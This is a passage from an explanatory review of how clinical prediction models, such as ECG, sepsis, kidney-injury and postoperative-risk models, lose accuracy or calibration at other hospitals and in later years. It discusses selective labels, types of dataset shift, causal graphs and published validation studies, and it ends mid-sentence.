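The researchers also suggest that full-record models get much of their accuracy from doctors' behaviour. The results are compatible with this but do not establish it. A failing heart affects both the patient's blood pressure and the doctor's orders, so two models could reach similar accuracy from different evidence. The experiment does establish that high accuracy alone does not prove that a model is using information about the patient's body that the doctors had missed. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that a model meant to guide individual decisions should at least beat their figures. This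 is a sensible minimum, though a model could also beat them by using a more detailed log of what the doctors did.

### Do direct measurements escape the problem?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a doctor's opinion does not change the trace. A model that reads ECGs might therefore be less sensitive to the habits of doctors and patients.

Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018), in *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models*, found some support for this. They used two types of model to predict whether emergency patients would have a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. One type used the past year's diagnoses and medications, and the other used the ECG trace. They trained each type separately on patients with more than eight hospital visits in the previous year and on patients with eight or fewer.

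For frequent visitors, the record-based model did clearly worse when trained on infrequent visitors than when trained on frequent visitors. With ECGs, the choice of training group made little difference. Among patients with the same troponin outcome, the ECG scores were also distributed more similarly across the two groups than the record-based scores were. This test measured stability between two groups within one hospital network, so it does not show that an ECG model would work at another hospital.

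Another limit is that Miller and colleagues could train and test only on patients whom doctors had chosen to test for troponin, because the others had no label. Researchers call these selective labels. Eight years later, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) looked at what happens to ECG models outside the tested group in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*.

The researchers started with emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube to the heart to examine its arteries. Three ECG models learned to predict which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits without catheterisation or a stress test. Nobody knew the state of these patients' arteries, so the outcome was a major cardiac event within 30 days. The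 AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, all below 0.5, which means the models tended to give higher scores to the patients who did not have an event.

Such a reversal can happen when some disease doesn't show on an ECG. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors catheterise 60% of those with hidden disease, because of their symptoms or blood tests, but only 2% of those who are healthy. Among patients with an abnormal ECG, they catheterise 90% of those with hidden disease and 80% of the rest.

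| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with hidden disease | 50 | 50 |
| Patients with disease visible on the ECG | 0 | 300 |
| Patients catheterised | 49 | 805 |
| Share with disease, among those catheterised | 61% | 35% |
| Share with disease, among the rest | 2% | 33% |

A model trained on the catheterised patients will learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk, which is true of those patients but the opposite of the truth for everyone else. Doctors decided which patients with normal ECGs to catheterise, and so which entered the training data, for reasons that the ECG does not record. In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues found that the reversal occurred only with both selective testing and hidden disease. Reweighting the patients by their ECGs did not prevent it, because the weights had to include the information that doctors had acted on and the model lacked.

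The scores of about 0.75 and below 0.5 are not directly comparable, since the outcome changed along with the patients. But at least some types of cardiac event were predictable from ECGs. Schubert and colleagues trained further models on patients in Chongqing who had all had their arteries imaged, and applied them to the same untested American patients. Models for three overlapping types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but its muscle survives, scored only 0.310. The low score fits the explanation, since unstable angina can leave the ECG normal.

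Two details fit this explanation less well. One of the three heart attack types can also leave the ECG normal, and the researchers had expected it to be harder to detect, yet its model still scored 0.680. The Chongqing patients without unstable angina included people having heart attacks, so a model trained to tell the two groups apart could learn to give heart attack ECGs low scores. That would produce some of the reversal without any hidden information.

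Even so, the two ECG studies are compatible. Using an ECG removes doctors' decisions from the predictors, which probably helped in 2018, but leaves them in the labels. Miller and colleagues could test only on patients with labels, and such a test cannot detect the problem those decisions cause in the labels.

### Whether a model should use suspicion

In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) defend models that use information from doctors' decisions. A radiologist reading a scan wants to know who ordered it and why, and a pathologist asks what led to the biopsy. If human experts use such clues, Lasko and colleagues see no reason why a model shouldn't. Agniel and colleagues similarly object to treating the effects of doctors' test ordering as noise, because a test ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and examination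 of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the record.

This is right about accuracy. But a score based mainly on a doctor's own orders cannot give that doctor new information, whereas a radiologist can, by combining the reason for the scan with the image.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients at Hospital B develop sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test for 70 of them and for 90 of the 900 patients who don't develop it. A model whose only input is whether the test was ordered will predict a 44% risk of sepsis for patients with an order (70 of 160) and a 3.6% risk for those without one (30 of 840). Its calibration is perfect, and its AUROC is 0.80, counting ties as half.

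A manager planning beds would find this model useful. The predicted risks add up to the correct 100 cases, and the manager has no other way to learn what every doctor in the building suspects. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend such models for staffing and other planning. A doctor taking over an unfamiliar ward at night might also benefit from them.

The model is useless as an alarm for the doctor who ordered the tests, because it flags only patients whom somebody has already thought to test. It assigns a reassuring risk of 3.6% to the 30 patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, who would have benefited most from an alarm. The model could also confuse the doctor. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a clinician who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out, while the model still reports a high risk because the test was ordered.

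They also suggest a way to use the difference. If a model trained on doctors' actions predicts low risk for a patient, and a model that uses the patient's scan predicts high risk, then either the scan model is wrong or the doctors have missed something, and both possibilities are worth checking.

The Hospital B model also depends on local habits. Hospital C has the same patients and sepsis rate, but its protocol requires a lactate test for everyone. There, the model gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 44%, so it predicts about 440 cases when there are actually 100, and its AUROC is 0.5. A real model has other predictors and would fail less completely. Researchers can estimate how much it depends on local habits by altering the order times in test records.

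Lasko and colleagues warn that a powerful model can learn much finer patterns than this, such as what it means when a particular physician orders a test or when a chest X-ray comes from a particular machine. Removing all such patterns could make the model much less accurate, but a model that keeps them may need retraining wherever doctors order tests differently, including at Hospital B if it adopts Hospital C's protocol.

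## The ways one hospital's data can differ from another's

A model that was perfectly calibrated at Hospital B failed at Hospital C because of Hospital C's lactate protocol, and protocols are only one of the things that vary between hospitals. Builders of diagnostic programs ran into this problem early. Homer Warner's 1961 model, the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, failed on patients from elsewhere. Some twenty years later, after large surveys had shown how much the frequency and presentation of diseases varied from place to place, Tim de Dombal doubted that a program built on one site's data would ever work at other sites.

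### Four kinds of shift

Statisticians classify such differences by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes. This is the share of patients with each combination of predictors X and outcome Y, and it can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. Under concept shift, the patients look the same but P(Y | X) changes, perhaps because a revised treatment protocol has improved survival. Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not, as when a disease is more common in one town but has the same symptoms there. Under what Butler and colleagues call anti-causal feature shift, the disease is equally common but P(X | Y) changes, for instance because a hospital has bought another scanner and the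 disease looks different on it. Real cases usually combine several of these shifts.

Identifying the type of shift is useful because two types have a standard correction, as Castro, Walker and Glocker explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019). For covariate shift, researchers weight each training patient by P_new(x)/P_old(x), so that the training data match the new hospital's mix of patients. For label shift, they weight by P_new(y)/P_old(y) instead. The first correction assumes that P(Y | X) stays fixed, and the second assumes that P(X | Y) does. When P(Y | X) changes because two centres label the same scan differently, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the labelling changed.

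Differences in P(X) are easy to find. In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, a classifier distinguished American hospitals using data on their intensive care patients, with a mean AUROC of 0.94. The paper calls this covariate shift, but covariate shift also requires P(Y | X) to stay the same, which the classifier does not test.

The size of a shift also does not reliably predict how much a model's performance will drop. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) compared ten hospitals from the same database and found only a low correlation between the two.

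### One label, several causes

Suppose Hospital B's pneumonia patients are just like Hospital A's and benefit just as much from intensive care. The hospitals differ only in their treatment policy. Hospital A gives intensive care to 90% of asthmatics and 20% of other patients, while Hospital B gives it to 20% of both groups.

Asthmatics at Hospital B therefore die at a rate of 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 20% = 17.2%, but Hospital A's model predicts 7.4%. Its prediction of 10.6% for patients without asthma is still correct, so it wrongly ranks asthmatics as the lower-risk group.

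This is a concept shift, because P(Y | X) has changed and P(X) has not. But an identical shift could have another cause. Suppose Hospital C follows Hospital A's policy, but its asthmatics have worse lungs in a way the records don't show. Of these patients, 15% die with intensive care and 37% die without it. Their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 37%, which is again 17.2%.

Hospitals B and C have indistinguishable data on patients' findings and deaths, but they have different needs. Hospital B could prevent 14 deaths for every 100 additional asthmatics it sent to intensive care, while Hospital C already sends nearly all of its asthmatics there.

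### Graphs with a node for the hospital

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. Butler and colleagues add a square node for the environment, which can be a hospital, a period or a study. An arrow from this node to a variable means that the variable's distribution, given its other direct causes, can differ between environments. Leaving out that arrow assumes that the variable depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment.

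In the pneumonia example, asthma affects death directly and also through intensive care:

asthma → intensive care → death

asthma → death

In the diagram comparing Hospitals A and B, the only arrow from the hospital node goes to intensive care. Patients with the same recorded features and treatment therefore have the same death rate at both hospitals, P(Y | X, A). The death rate given recorded features alone, P(Y | X), differs because the hospitals send such patients to intensive care at different rates. In the diagram comparing Hospitals A and C, the arrow goes to the unrecorded state of the patients' lungs, so P(Y | X, A) differs too.

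Experts can draw such a graph from what they know about the hospitals, or researchers can try to learn it from data. Singh and colleagues learned theirs from intensive care records from across the United States, using an algorithm that allows for unmeasured variables. All fourteen predictors in their mortality model differed by hospital, directly or indirectly. Arrows ran directly from hospital only to age, race (which they added for the analysis), three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory tests, and the differences in the other predictors followed from these.

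That narrows down the possible causes but does not identify the actual one. The graph's only node for treatments or staff decisions was whether the stay was for planned surgery. Its arrow from the hospital to urine output, for example, could reflect differences in patients, drugs or measurement habits.

### Repairing the model at Hospital B

Reweighting by patients' traits changes nothing at Hospital B because the two hospitals have the same mix of patients, so every weight equals 1. Reweighting would not help even if the mixes differed, because doubling the weight of every asthmatic at Hospital A doubles both the deaths and the patients counted in that group, which leaves its death rate at 7.4%.

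Local recalibration, which adjusts the model to outcomes recorded at the new hospital, might work, depending on how much of the model the hospital adjusts. Suppose, as before, that 10% of patients have asthma and that asthma is the only predictor.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's model | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| Reweighted by patients' traits | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| Baseline adjusted to Hospital B's overall death rate | 8.1% | 11.6% |
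| Asthma effect re-estimated at Hospital B | 17.2% | 10.6% |
| Recorded deaths at Hospital B | 17.2% | 10.6% |

The simplest recalibration changes only the baseline, which raises or lowers everyone's odds by the same factor. The average prediction then matches Hospital B's overall death rate of 11.3%, but the predicted risk for asthmatics is still less than half of what it should be, and the prediction for everyone else is now wrong. Many recalibrations also multiply the scores by a slope. The slope would have to be negative to put the two groups in the right order, and in a model with more predictors, such as age, that would give older patients lower predicted risks. Only re-estimating the effect of asthma gives correct predictions for both groups.

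Even the corrected figure of 17.2% is a factual risk under Hospital B's policy, whereas an asthmatic's risk without intensive care is 20%. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) treats a change in later treatment as both a dataset shift and a "what if" question, because a model used under a new policy has to predict outcomes for care that the training patients did not receive.

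Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, used a simulation to isolate the effect of treatment policy. They generated a day of hospital measurements for patients treated under different policies, trained the same kind of model on each set, and scored the same test patients with each model. Switching from one training policy to another changed a patient's score by an average of 8 points out of 100, and a third policy changed it by 16.

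*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) argues against adjusting a model before anyone knows why it is wrong. In its hypothetical example, a cancer model is miscalibrated at a second hospital because pathologists there grade tumours differently. If that hospital is about to adopt the first hospital's grading, the original model will soon work better there than the recalibrated one. Hospital B would face the same problem if it were about to start sending most asthmatics to intensive care. Swaminathan and colleagues concede that a hospital may lack the expertise and data to find the cause. Doctors there may also need usable predictions in the meantime.

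### Where the changes come from

Butler and colleagues sort the sources of change into three broad groups that can overlap: the population; how hospitals select, treat and measure patients; and the definitions in use.

Patient populations differ in age, severity and other illnesses, partly because of who refers patients where. Swaminathan and colleagues collected published attempts to explain miscalibration, several of which involve these differences. A model for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, was developed on data from a community study and underestimated risk among stroke patients at an academic hospital. A model for death after a heart attack was developed on data from a clinical trial and underestimated risk in the community, where patients tend to be older and have more other illnesses. A different mix of patients can also make a model look better. Its accuracy may rise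 at a hospital that sees more of an easily recognised form of a disease.

Treatment can change a model's accuracy even when it isn't recorded as a predictor. A model for delirium in intensive care overestimated risk in a multinational study, and the investigators suggested that differences in sedation and admission policy were the cause. A model for heart and metabolic disease also overestimated risk in a later period, when more people took statins and blood pressure drugs. These explanations are plausible, but investigators suggested most of them after seeing the results, and few would be enough to prove cause.

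A treatment used as a predictor can mean different things in different clinics. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe dementia within two years partly from prescriptions of donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A prescription indicates that severe dementia is near if the clinic prescribes donepezil only for advanced symptoms, but it is much weaker evidence if the clinic prescribes the drug at the first signs.

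Admission policy can create a pattern that doesn't exist outside the hospital. In another of their examples, heart failure and severe asthma are unrelated in the population but both lead to admission. As an extreme case, suppose 10% of people have severe heart failure and a hospital admits only people with that, severe asthma or both. Every patient without asthma then has severe heart failure, compared with 10% of those with asthma, so asthma appears to protect against heart failure. A hospital that admitted everyone would find 10% in both groups. Researchers can correct for this by weighting patients by one over their chance of admission, but they need data on people the hospital turned away. Weighting would still fail in the extreme case because people with neither condition have no chance of admission.

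Selection also makes it harder to correct for covariate shift. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) takes a model that predicts abnormal laboratory values at one American hospital and evaluates it at three others. The outcome is known only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Accuracy estimates that corrected only for the mix of patients, or only for the missing tests, could be misleading. The least biased estimates corrected for both.

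Measurement varies in more mundane ways. One clinic weighs its patients and another asks them their weight. Scores on the Glasgow coma scale, which rates consciousness, depend partly on who does the scoring. Data also change within a single hospital. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the difference between weekdays and weekends as a natural experiment, and argues that a model should at least cope with such shifts.

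Changes in definition alter what an entry means. Covid-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so earlier cases are recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. Changes in definition and measurement can also happen together. One model underestimated the risk of prostate cancer in later patients, possibly because measurement had changed, with doctors taking twelve biopsy samples instead of six. The definition had also changed over the same years, as pathologists began to grade more tumours as high-grade. Differences in how family history was recorded may also have contributed. The research study behind the model had asked every participant about it, whereas clinics tend to note only the striking cases.

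Some models fail at a new hospital because of how researchers built or used them, not because the hospitals differ. Overfitting is the familiar cause, and data leaks are harder to see. If researchers follow patients with sepsis only until onset but follow the others until discharge, the model can use a long time since admission to identify patients without sepsis. CheXNet, a program that reads chest X-rays, was first tested on data split by image, so pictures of one patient could be in both the training and test sets. Its developers corrected this, but the program still did badly at other sites.

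A model can also fail because two hospitals use different codes for equivalent blood tests or report the results in different units. It can fail when users misinterpret its predictions, for example when doctors read a pneumonia patient's risk in hospital as the risk at home. Careful model building can prevent most of these faults, but hospitals can still differ in how they treat, test and admit patients. Nobody seems to have measured how many failures each kind of cause accounts for.

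### Which measure should move when the patients change

The direction of cause and effect between predictors and outcome also affects how a failure shows up. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) defines a shift in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while their effects stay the same. If the predictors cause the outcome, as age contributes to death, the shift is in the distribution of the predictors, P(X). If the outcome causes the predictors, as an infection causes a fever, the shift is in the distribution of the outcome, P(Y).

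Calibration depends on P(Y | X), so it should hold when P(X) changes. AUROC compares the scores of patients with and without the outcome, so it depends on P(X | Y) and should stay the same when P(Y) changes. A hypothetical model for the first case predicts death from whether a patient is over 75. One for the second case detects an infection with a test that is positive in 80% of infected patients and 20% of the rest.

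| Setting | Risk if over 75 or test positive | Risk otherwise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, 50% of patients over 75 | 30% | 5% | 0.72 |
| Death, 90% of patients over 75 | 30% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Infection, 10% of patients infected | 31% | 3% | 0.80 |
| Infection, 30% of patients infected | 63% | 10% | 0.80 |

The age model's AUROC falls sharply at a hospital where most patients are old, because the patients there differ less, but its predicted risks remain correct. The infection model ranks patients equally well at both hospitals, but if it was trained at the one where 10% of patients are infected, it predicts half the true risk for patients who test positive at the other.

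For a model to stay calibrated at a new hospital, the probability of the outcome given the predictors, P(Y | X), must be the same at both hospitals, and the training data must include every kind of patient the new hospital sees. The predicted risks must also be correct for each kind of patient, because errors that cancel out in one mix of patients may not cancel out in another. For AUROC to stay the same, the distribution of the predictors given the outcome, P(X | Y), must be the same at both hospitals. If a third factor causes both the predictor and the outcome, as smoking causes yellow fingers and lung cancer, both calibration and AUROC can change.

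Hospital B does not meet the conditions for calibration to hold, because treatment depends on the hospital, which changes P(Y | X). This is true even though asthma is a cause of death in pneumonia. The same reasoning helps explain EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model whose predicted risks came to far exceed actual mortality while its AUROC showed no steady decline. A change in measured case mix alone should not cause this in a well-calibrated model of prognosis, so something else, such as the quality of surgery, had probably changed.

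When a model is tested at a new site, a change in only one of the two measures is better evidence that it is robust than no change in either. Researchers tend to be reassured when both stay the same, but van Amsterdam points out that this usually means the sites were too similar to test robustness.

Van Amsterdam checked part of the theory on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As the theory predicts, relative changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data had no usable figures on calibration, so that half of the claim went untested. Reviews of diagnostic tests also provide evidence against a strict version of the theory, since they find that sensitivity and specificity vary with how common a disease is. One likely reason is that places with more of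 a disease also see more severe cases, which changes P(X | Y).

Sepsis models mix both directions. Old age and recent surgery make sepsis more likely, while fever and a fast heartbeat can result from it. What happens then depends on where the shift enters. Suppose a model uses age and fever, and fever depends only on whether the patient has sepsis. For each possible value of Y,

P(Y | age, fever) ∝ P(Y | age) P(fever | Y)

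If a second hospital differs only in having older patients, P(Y | age) and P(fever | Y) stay the same, so the model stays calibrated, though its AUROC may change. If the hospital does more surgery, which the model leaves out, sepsis is more common at every age. P(Y | age) then changes, so the model is no longer calibrated, and its AUROC can change too. The same happens if nurses take temperatures differently, because that changes P(fever | Y). Van Amsterdam expects a model that includes effects of the disease to need recalibration at nearly every new site.

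Real sepsis models have dozens of such predictors. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) compared 48 measurements that change over time, such as respiratory rate and blood pressure, across one Swiss and two American intensive care databases. Seven measurements differed by a medium or large amount between the two American databases. The Swiss database differed by that much from one American database on 18 measurements and from the other on 16.

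One type of neural network trained on Boston patients had an AUROC of 0.75 when tested in Boston and 0.68 when tested in Switzerland. If the only difference had been how common sepsis was, the AUROC should have stayed about the same. A network trained on the other American database, which covers many hospitals, dropped only from 0.70 on that database to 0.69 on the same Swiss patients. AUROC alone can't show whether this network was stable or whether several changes cancelled out, which is just as possible when so many measurements shifted.

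## How much accuracy is lost in other hospitals and later years

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care patients. Only 84 of them tested a model at a hospital that had supplied no training data. AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 in the 82 of these that reported it. The network that lost 0.07 between Boston and Switzerland therefore did somewhat worse than average.

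Individual changes in AUROC ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, and 5.5% gained more than 0.05. Small samples explain some of this variation. In a test on 330 patients, 30 of whom die, a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 can easily score anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, so one such test can't detect a loss of 0.037. But the results in the review varied much more than sampling error would explain.

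The average may also be too optimistic. Researchers who plan to test a model elsewhere may build a more robust one, and nobody knows how the models in the other 488 studies would have performed. The range of test hospitals is also narrow. Of the 84 studies, 70 used MIMIC, eICU (a database covering 208 American hospitals) or both, and 36 used nothing else.

### Between American and European intensive care units

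In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) converted four databases to a common format and applied models trained on one database to the others. The databases were MIMIC-IV, eICU, one from Amsterdam and one from Switzerland, and together they covered 334,812 intensive care stays. Neural networks predicted death once, 24 hours into the stay. They also predicted, every hour, whether acute kidney injury or sepsis would begin within the next six hours.

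| Outcome | AUROC, trained and tested on one database | AUROC, trained on the other three databases |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.84–0.86 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.83–0.89 | 0.68–0.86 |
| Sepsis | 0.74–0.82 | 0.71–0.79 |

Models trained on a single database sometimes did much worse. The kidney injury model from Amsterdam lost 0.21 on eICU, where the patients were very different. Surgical cases made up 72% of the Amsterdam admissions, while 79% of eICU admissions were medical. Kidney injury was recorded in 19% of the Amsterdam patients and 38% of the eICU patients. Training on three databases usually worked about as well as training on the best single one, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which one will be best.

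*Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (Moor, Bennet and colleagues, 2021) found a larger loss for sepsis, using 156,309 stays from five American, Dutch and Swiss databases. On the four databases with matching variables, the average AUROC was 0.847 when models were tested on patients from the database they were trained on. It was 0.761 when they were tested on a different database, even though this figure combined models from all the other databases. At a cut-off that caught 80% of cases, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 39% to 29%, and the typical warning time before onset fell by more than half, from 3.7 hours to 1.75.

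Moor and colleagues left antibiotics, intravenous fluids and blood pressure drugs out of the predictors so that the model couldn't rely on signs that doctors had already started treating sepsis. This evidently wasn't enough to make it work as well at other hospitals. The model still used the pattern of laboratory testing to predict sepsis, so local testing habits could have affected its scores.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) found a still larger drop when a network trained on Boston data (MIMIC-IV) was applied to 40,132 intensive care stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin between 2012 and 2021. AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. With the cut-off set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, patients without sepsis set off an alarm about once every four hours in the Boston data and more than once every two hours in Berlin.

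The definition of sepsis differed between Berlin and Boston. The Berlin data had no record of cultures, so the researchers counted an infection as suspected when a patient received antibiotics for at least three days. Only 74% of the Boston patients with sepsis had received them for that long. Moor and colleagues had compared a similar substitute with the usual definition of suspected infection, using data that allowed both. Of those who met at least one of the two definitions, 69% met both.

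The gap between the hospitals also depended on which hours of each stay were included. Patients without sepsis are usually stable just before they leave intensive care, which makes them easy to rank below patients about to develop it. When the researchers matched the observation periods of the two groups, AUROC fell by 0.06 in Boston and hardly changed in Berlin, so the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. They prefer the unmatched figures because a real ward monitors patients until they leave. That seems right for judging an alarm, but the drop in Boston means that part of the Boston model's better performance there came from recognising patients who were nearly ready to leave.

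### Kidney injury across American health systems

Accuracy can fall even between health systems in the same country. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied six systems in the central United States. They trained a model on records from one system, with 153,821 hospital stays, to predict kidney injury over the next 48 hours, then applied it to the five others. For moderate or severe injury, AUROC was 0.81 on later patients in the original system and between 0.68 and 0.80 in the other systems.

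Some of the accuracy was lost because of differences in how the systems coded drugs. The model's second most important variable was a code for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. All six systems had converted their records to a shared format, but each coded the drug at a different level of detail, and the code the model used did not appear at any of the other five. Doctors there did use vancomycin, but the model could not detect it.

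Other kidney models have had equally mixed results. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of such models, lists one with an AUROC of 0.720 in internal testing, 0.577 in one external test and 0.798 in another. Another model's AUROC was 0.911 in internal testing and between 0.760 and 0.865 at four other sites, where it also overestimated risk. Only two of the 13 studies in the review's table reported how well calibrated their models were.

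Some models remained accurate at other hospitals. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, tested a kidney injury model on about 500,000 admissions to six hospitals in three health systems. Its AUROCs were similarly high inside and outside the centre where they had built it. *A simple real-time model for predicting acute kidney injury in hospitalized patients* reports that a model from an academic hospital still performed well at two community hospitals.

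The second of these relied on laboratory results, whereas Song and colleagues used thousands of automatically extracted variables, including drug and procedure codes. Billing and drug codes often mean different things at different hospitals, while a creatinine value means nearly the same thing everywhere. The form of the model may matter too. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared a European university hospital with MIMIC-IV and found that simpler kinds of model transferred between hospitals more reliably than complex ones. In Berlin, logistic regression sometimes matched or beat the neural network. But when Song and colleagues tried a simpler method on the same records, it scored only 0.68 to 0.71 at the other systems. The choice of inputs seems the better explanation, though this is partly a guess because the studies differ in so many ways.

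### Why Sepsis Watch may have held up

Sepsis Watch, a warning system from Duke University's hospitals, kept a very high AUROC when tested at another health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 emergency department visits to Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. AUROCs ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites.

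Patient selection probably explains part of this. People come to an emergency department with anything from a sprained ankle to septic shock, and most are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. In intensive care nearly everybody is very ill, so an equally good model would get a lower AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve in the Ohio test was only 0.177 to 0.252. This measure is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, so on average about 75% to 82% of flags were false. When the outcome is rare, a model can rank patients well and still raise this many false alarms, but staff would notice them.

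The outcome definition may have helped as well. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes the Duke model that appears to underlie Sepsis Watch. The model's definition of sepsis requires, among other things, a blood culture order. If the Ohio test kept that definition, a low score for a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counted as correct, as it can under Sepsis-3. Doctors in Ohio and North Carolina presumably order cultures for similar patients, so a model that had learned to predict those orders would lose little accuracy in Ohio.

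Five of the people who developed the Duke model also worked on the Ohio test. They knew what each input was supposed to contain, so they were well placed to catch errors in mapping local data to the model, such as the kind of mismatch that removed vancomycin from the kidney model.

This makes the result weaker evidence about other hospitals, though it remains valid for Summa Health, which needs a system that works on its own patients under its own definition. All four sites belong to one health system, so they are not four independent tests.

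### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool is a British score that estimates the risk of death after surgery other than heart surgery. Libnanews reports that researchers tested it in 2019 on 360,140 patients in New Zealand. The AUROC was 0.906, but the predicted risks did not match the observed death rates well enough for use there. A surgeon could have used the score to decide which patients to watch most closely, but not to tell a patient their chance of dying.

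In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this among three hospitals of one Japanese medical school. They tested models on each hospital after training them on the other two. The data covered 35,702 adults, 10.9% of whom died or had another major complication within 30 days. Models that used data from the operation and the first six hours afterwards had AUROCs between 0.810 and 0.817.

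The probabilities were less reliable, even though the researchers had calibrated them on the training hospitals. A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slopes here were 0.875 to 0.902, so high predicted risks were too high and low ones too low. The intercepts were −0.367 to −0.222, so the models overestimated risk overall. The errors varied between hospitals.

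One possible reason is how the outcome was defined. Nishino and colleagues counted a patient as having a postoperative infection if doctors gave antibiotics for at least 72 hours after surgery, other than to prevent infection. A hospital whose surgeons usually finish a full course will therefore record more infections than one whose surgeons stop early, even if their patients are alike. They did not test this explanation, but infection was the most common part of the combined outcome, so even a modest difference in prescribing could shift the calibration.

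Outcome rates can differ widely between hospitals. *AI-based Postoperative Infection Prediction* reports postoperative infection rates of 14%, 14% and 4% at three hospitals. A model that kept predicting an average risk of 14% at the third hospital would predict more than three infections for each one that occurred. In the transatlantic study by Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, models trained on several databases often ranked patients well in a new database but overestimated their risk.

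A small fall in AUROC can accompany a large loss of usefulness. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues describe a 2019 competition to predict sepsis in which AUROCs fell only mildly at a new hospital. But on the organisers' other score, which rewarded timely warnings, the models did worse there than a program that never gave a warning.

### Later years at the same hospital

Models seem to lose less ranking accuracy in later years than in other hospitals. Song and colleagues trained their kidney model on patients from 2010 to 2016. For moderate or severe injury, its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out patients from those years, 0.81 on patients from 2017 and 2018 in the same health system, and 0.70 on patients from the other five health systems combined. The AUROC of another kidney model in the 2026 review fell from 0.88 to 0.84 in a later period and to 0.82 at another location.

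Some models show no meaningful drift. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, a review of models that predict death in intensive care, cites a study of more than 107,000 admissions to 15 hospitals in which machine learning models stayed well calibrated and performed well on later patients.

Calibration usually worsens first, as it did for EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model. The kidney model's predicted risks of any injury also failed a statistical test of calibration on the 2017 and 2018 patients, and a simple adjustment brought them closer to the observed rates. The errors may be too small to matter much to patients, since a test on 27,603 hospital stays can detect very small ones.

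A change of record system can reduce accuracy much more than several years of ordinary change. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor et al., 2019) examines the Boston intensive care data from before and after 2008, when the hospital replaced its record-keeping software. For one type of model that predicted death, AUROC fell by 0.29. Changes in the patients were too small to explain this drop. The new software stored the same measurements under new labels, so a model trained on the old labels could not use them. Grouping the labels by clinical meaning, so that every heart rate label was treated as the same measurement, reduced the loss to 0.06. The vancomycin failure had the same kind of cause, but it occurred at another hospital rather than in a later year.

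The covid-19 pandemic changed patients, treatments and staffing at the same time. The Sepsis Watch test in Ohio used visits from 2020 and 2021, while the Duke model it seems to be based on was trained on patients from 2014 and 2015. The high AUROCs in Ohio suggest that the pandemic did not severely damage the model's ability to rank patients by risk. But we can't tell from them what it would have scored in the same emergency departments in 2019, so a moderate loss remains possible. The Japanese data begin in 2021 and have no earlier period for comparison.

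### How much of the loss is real

A fall in AUROC can mean that a model suits the new hospital badly or that the new hospital's patients are harder to rank. Researchers can begin to separate these by training a second model on the new hospital's own data. Let A(s, t) be the AUROC of a model trained at hospital s and tested at hospital t. The apparent loss then splits in two:

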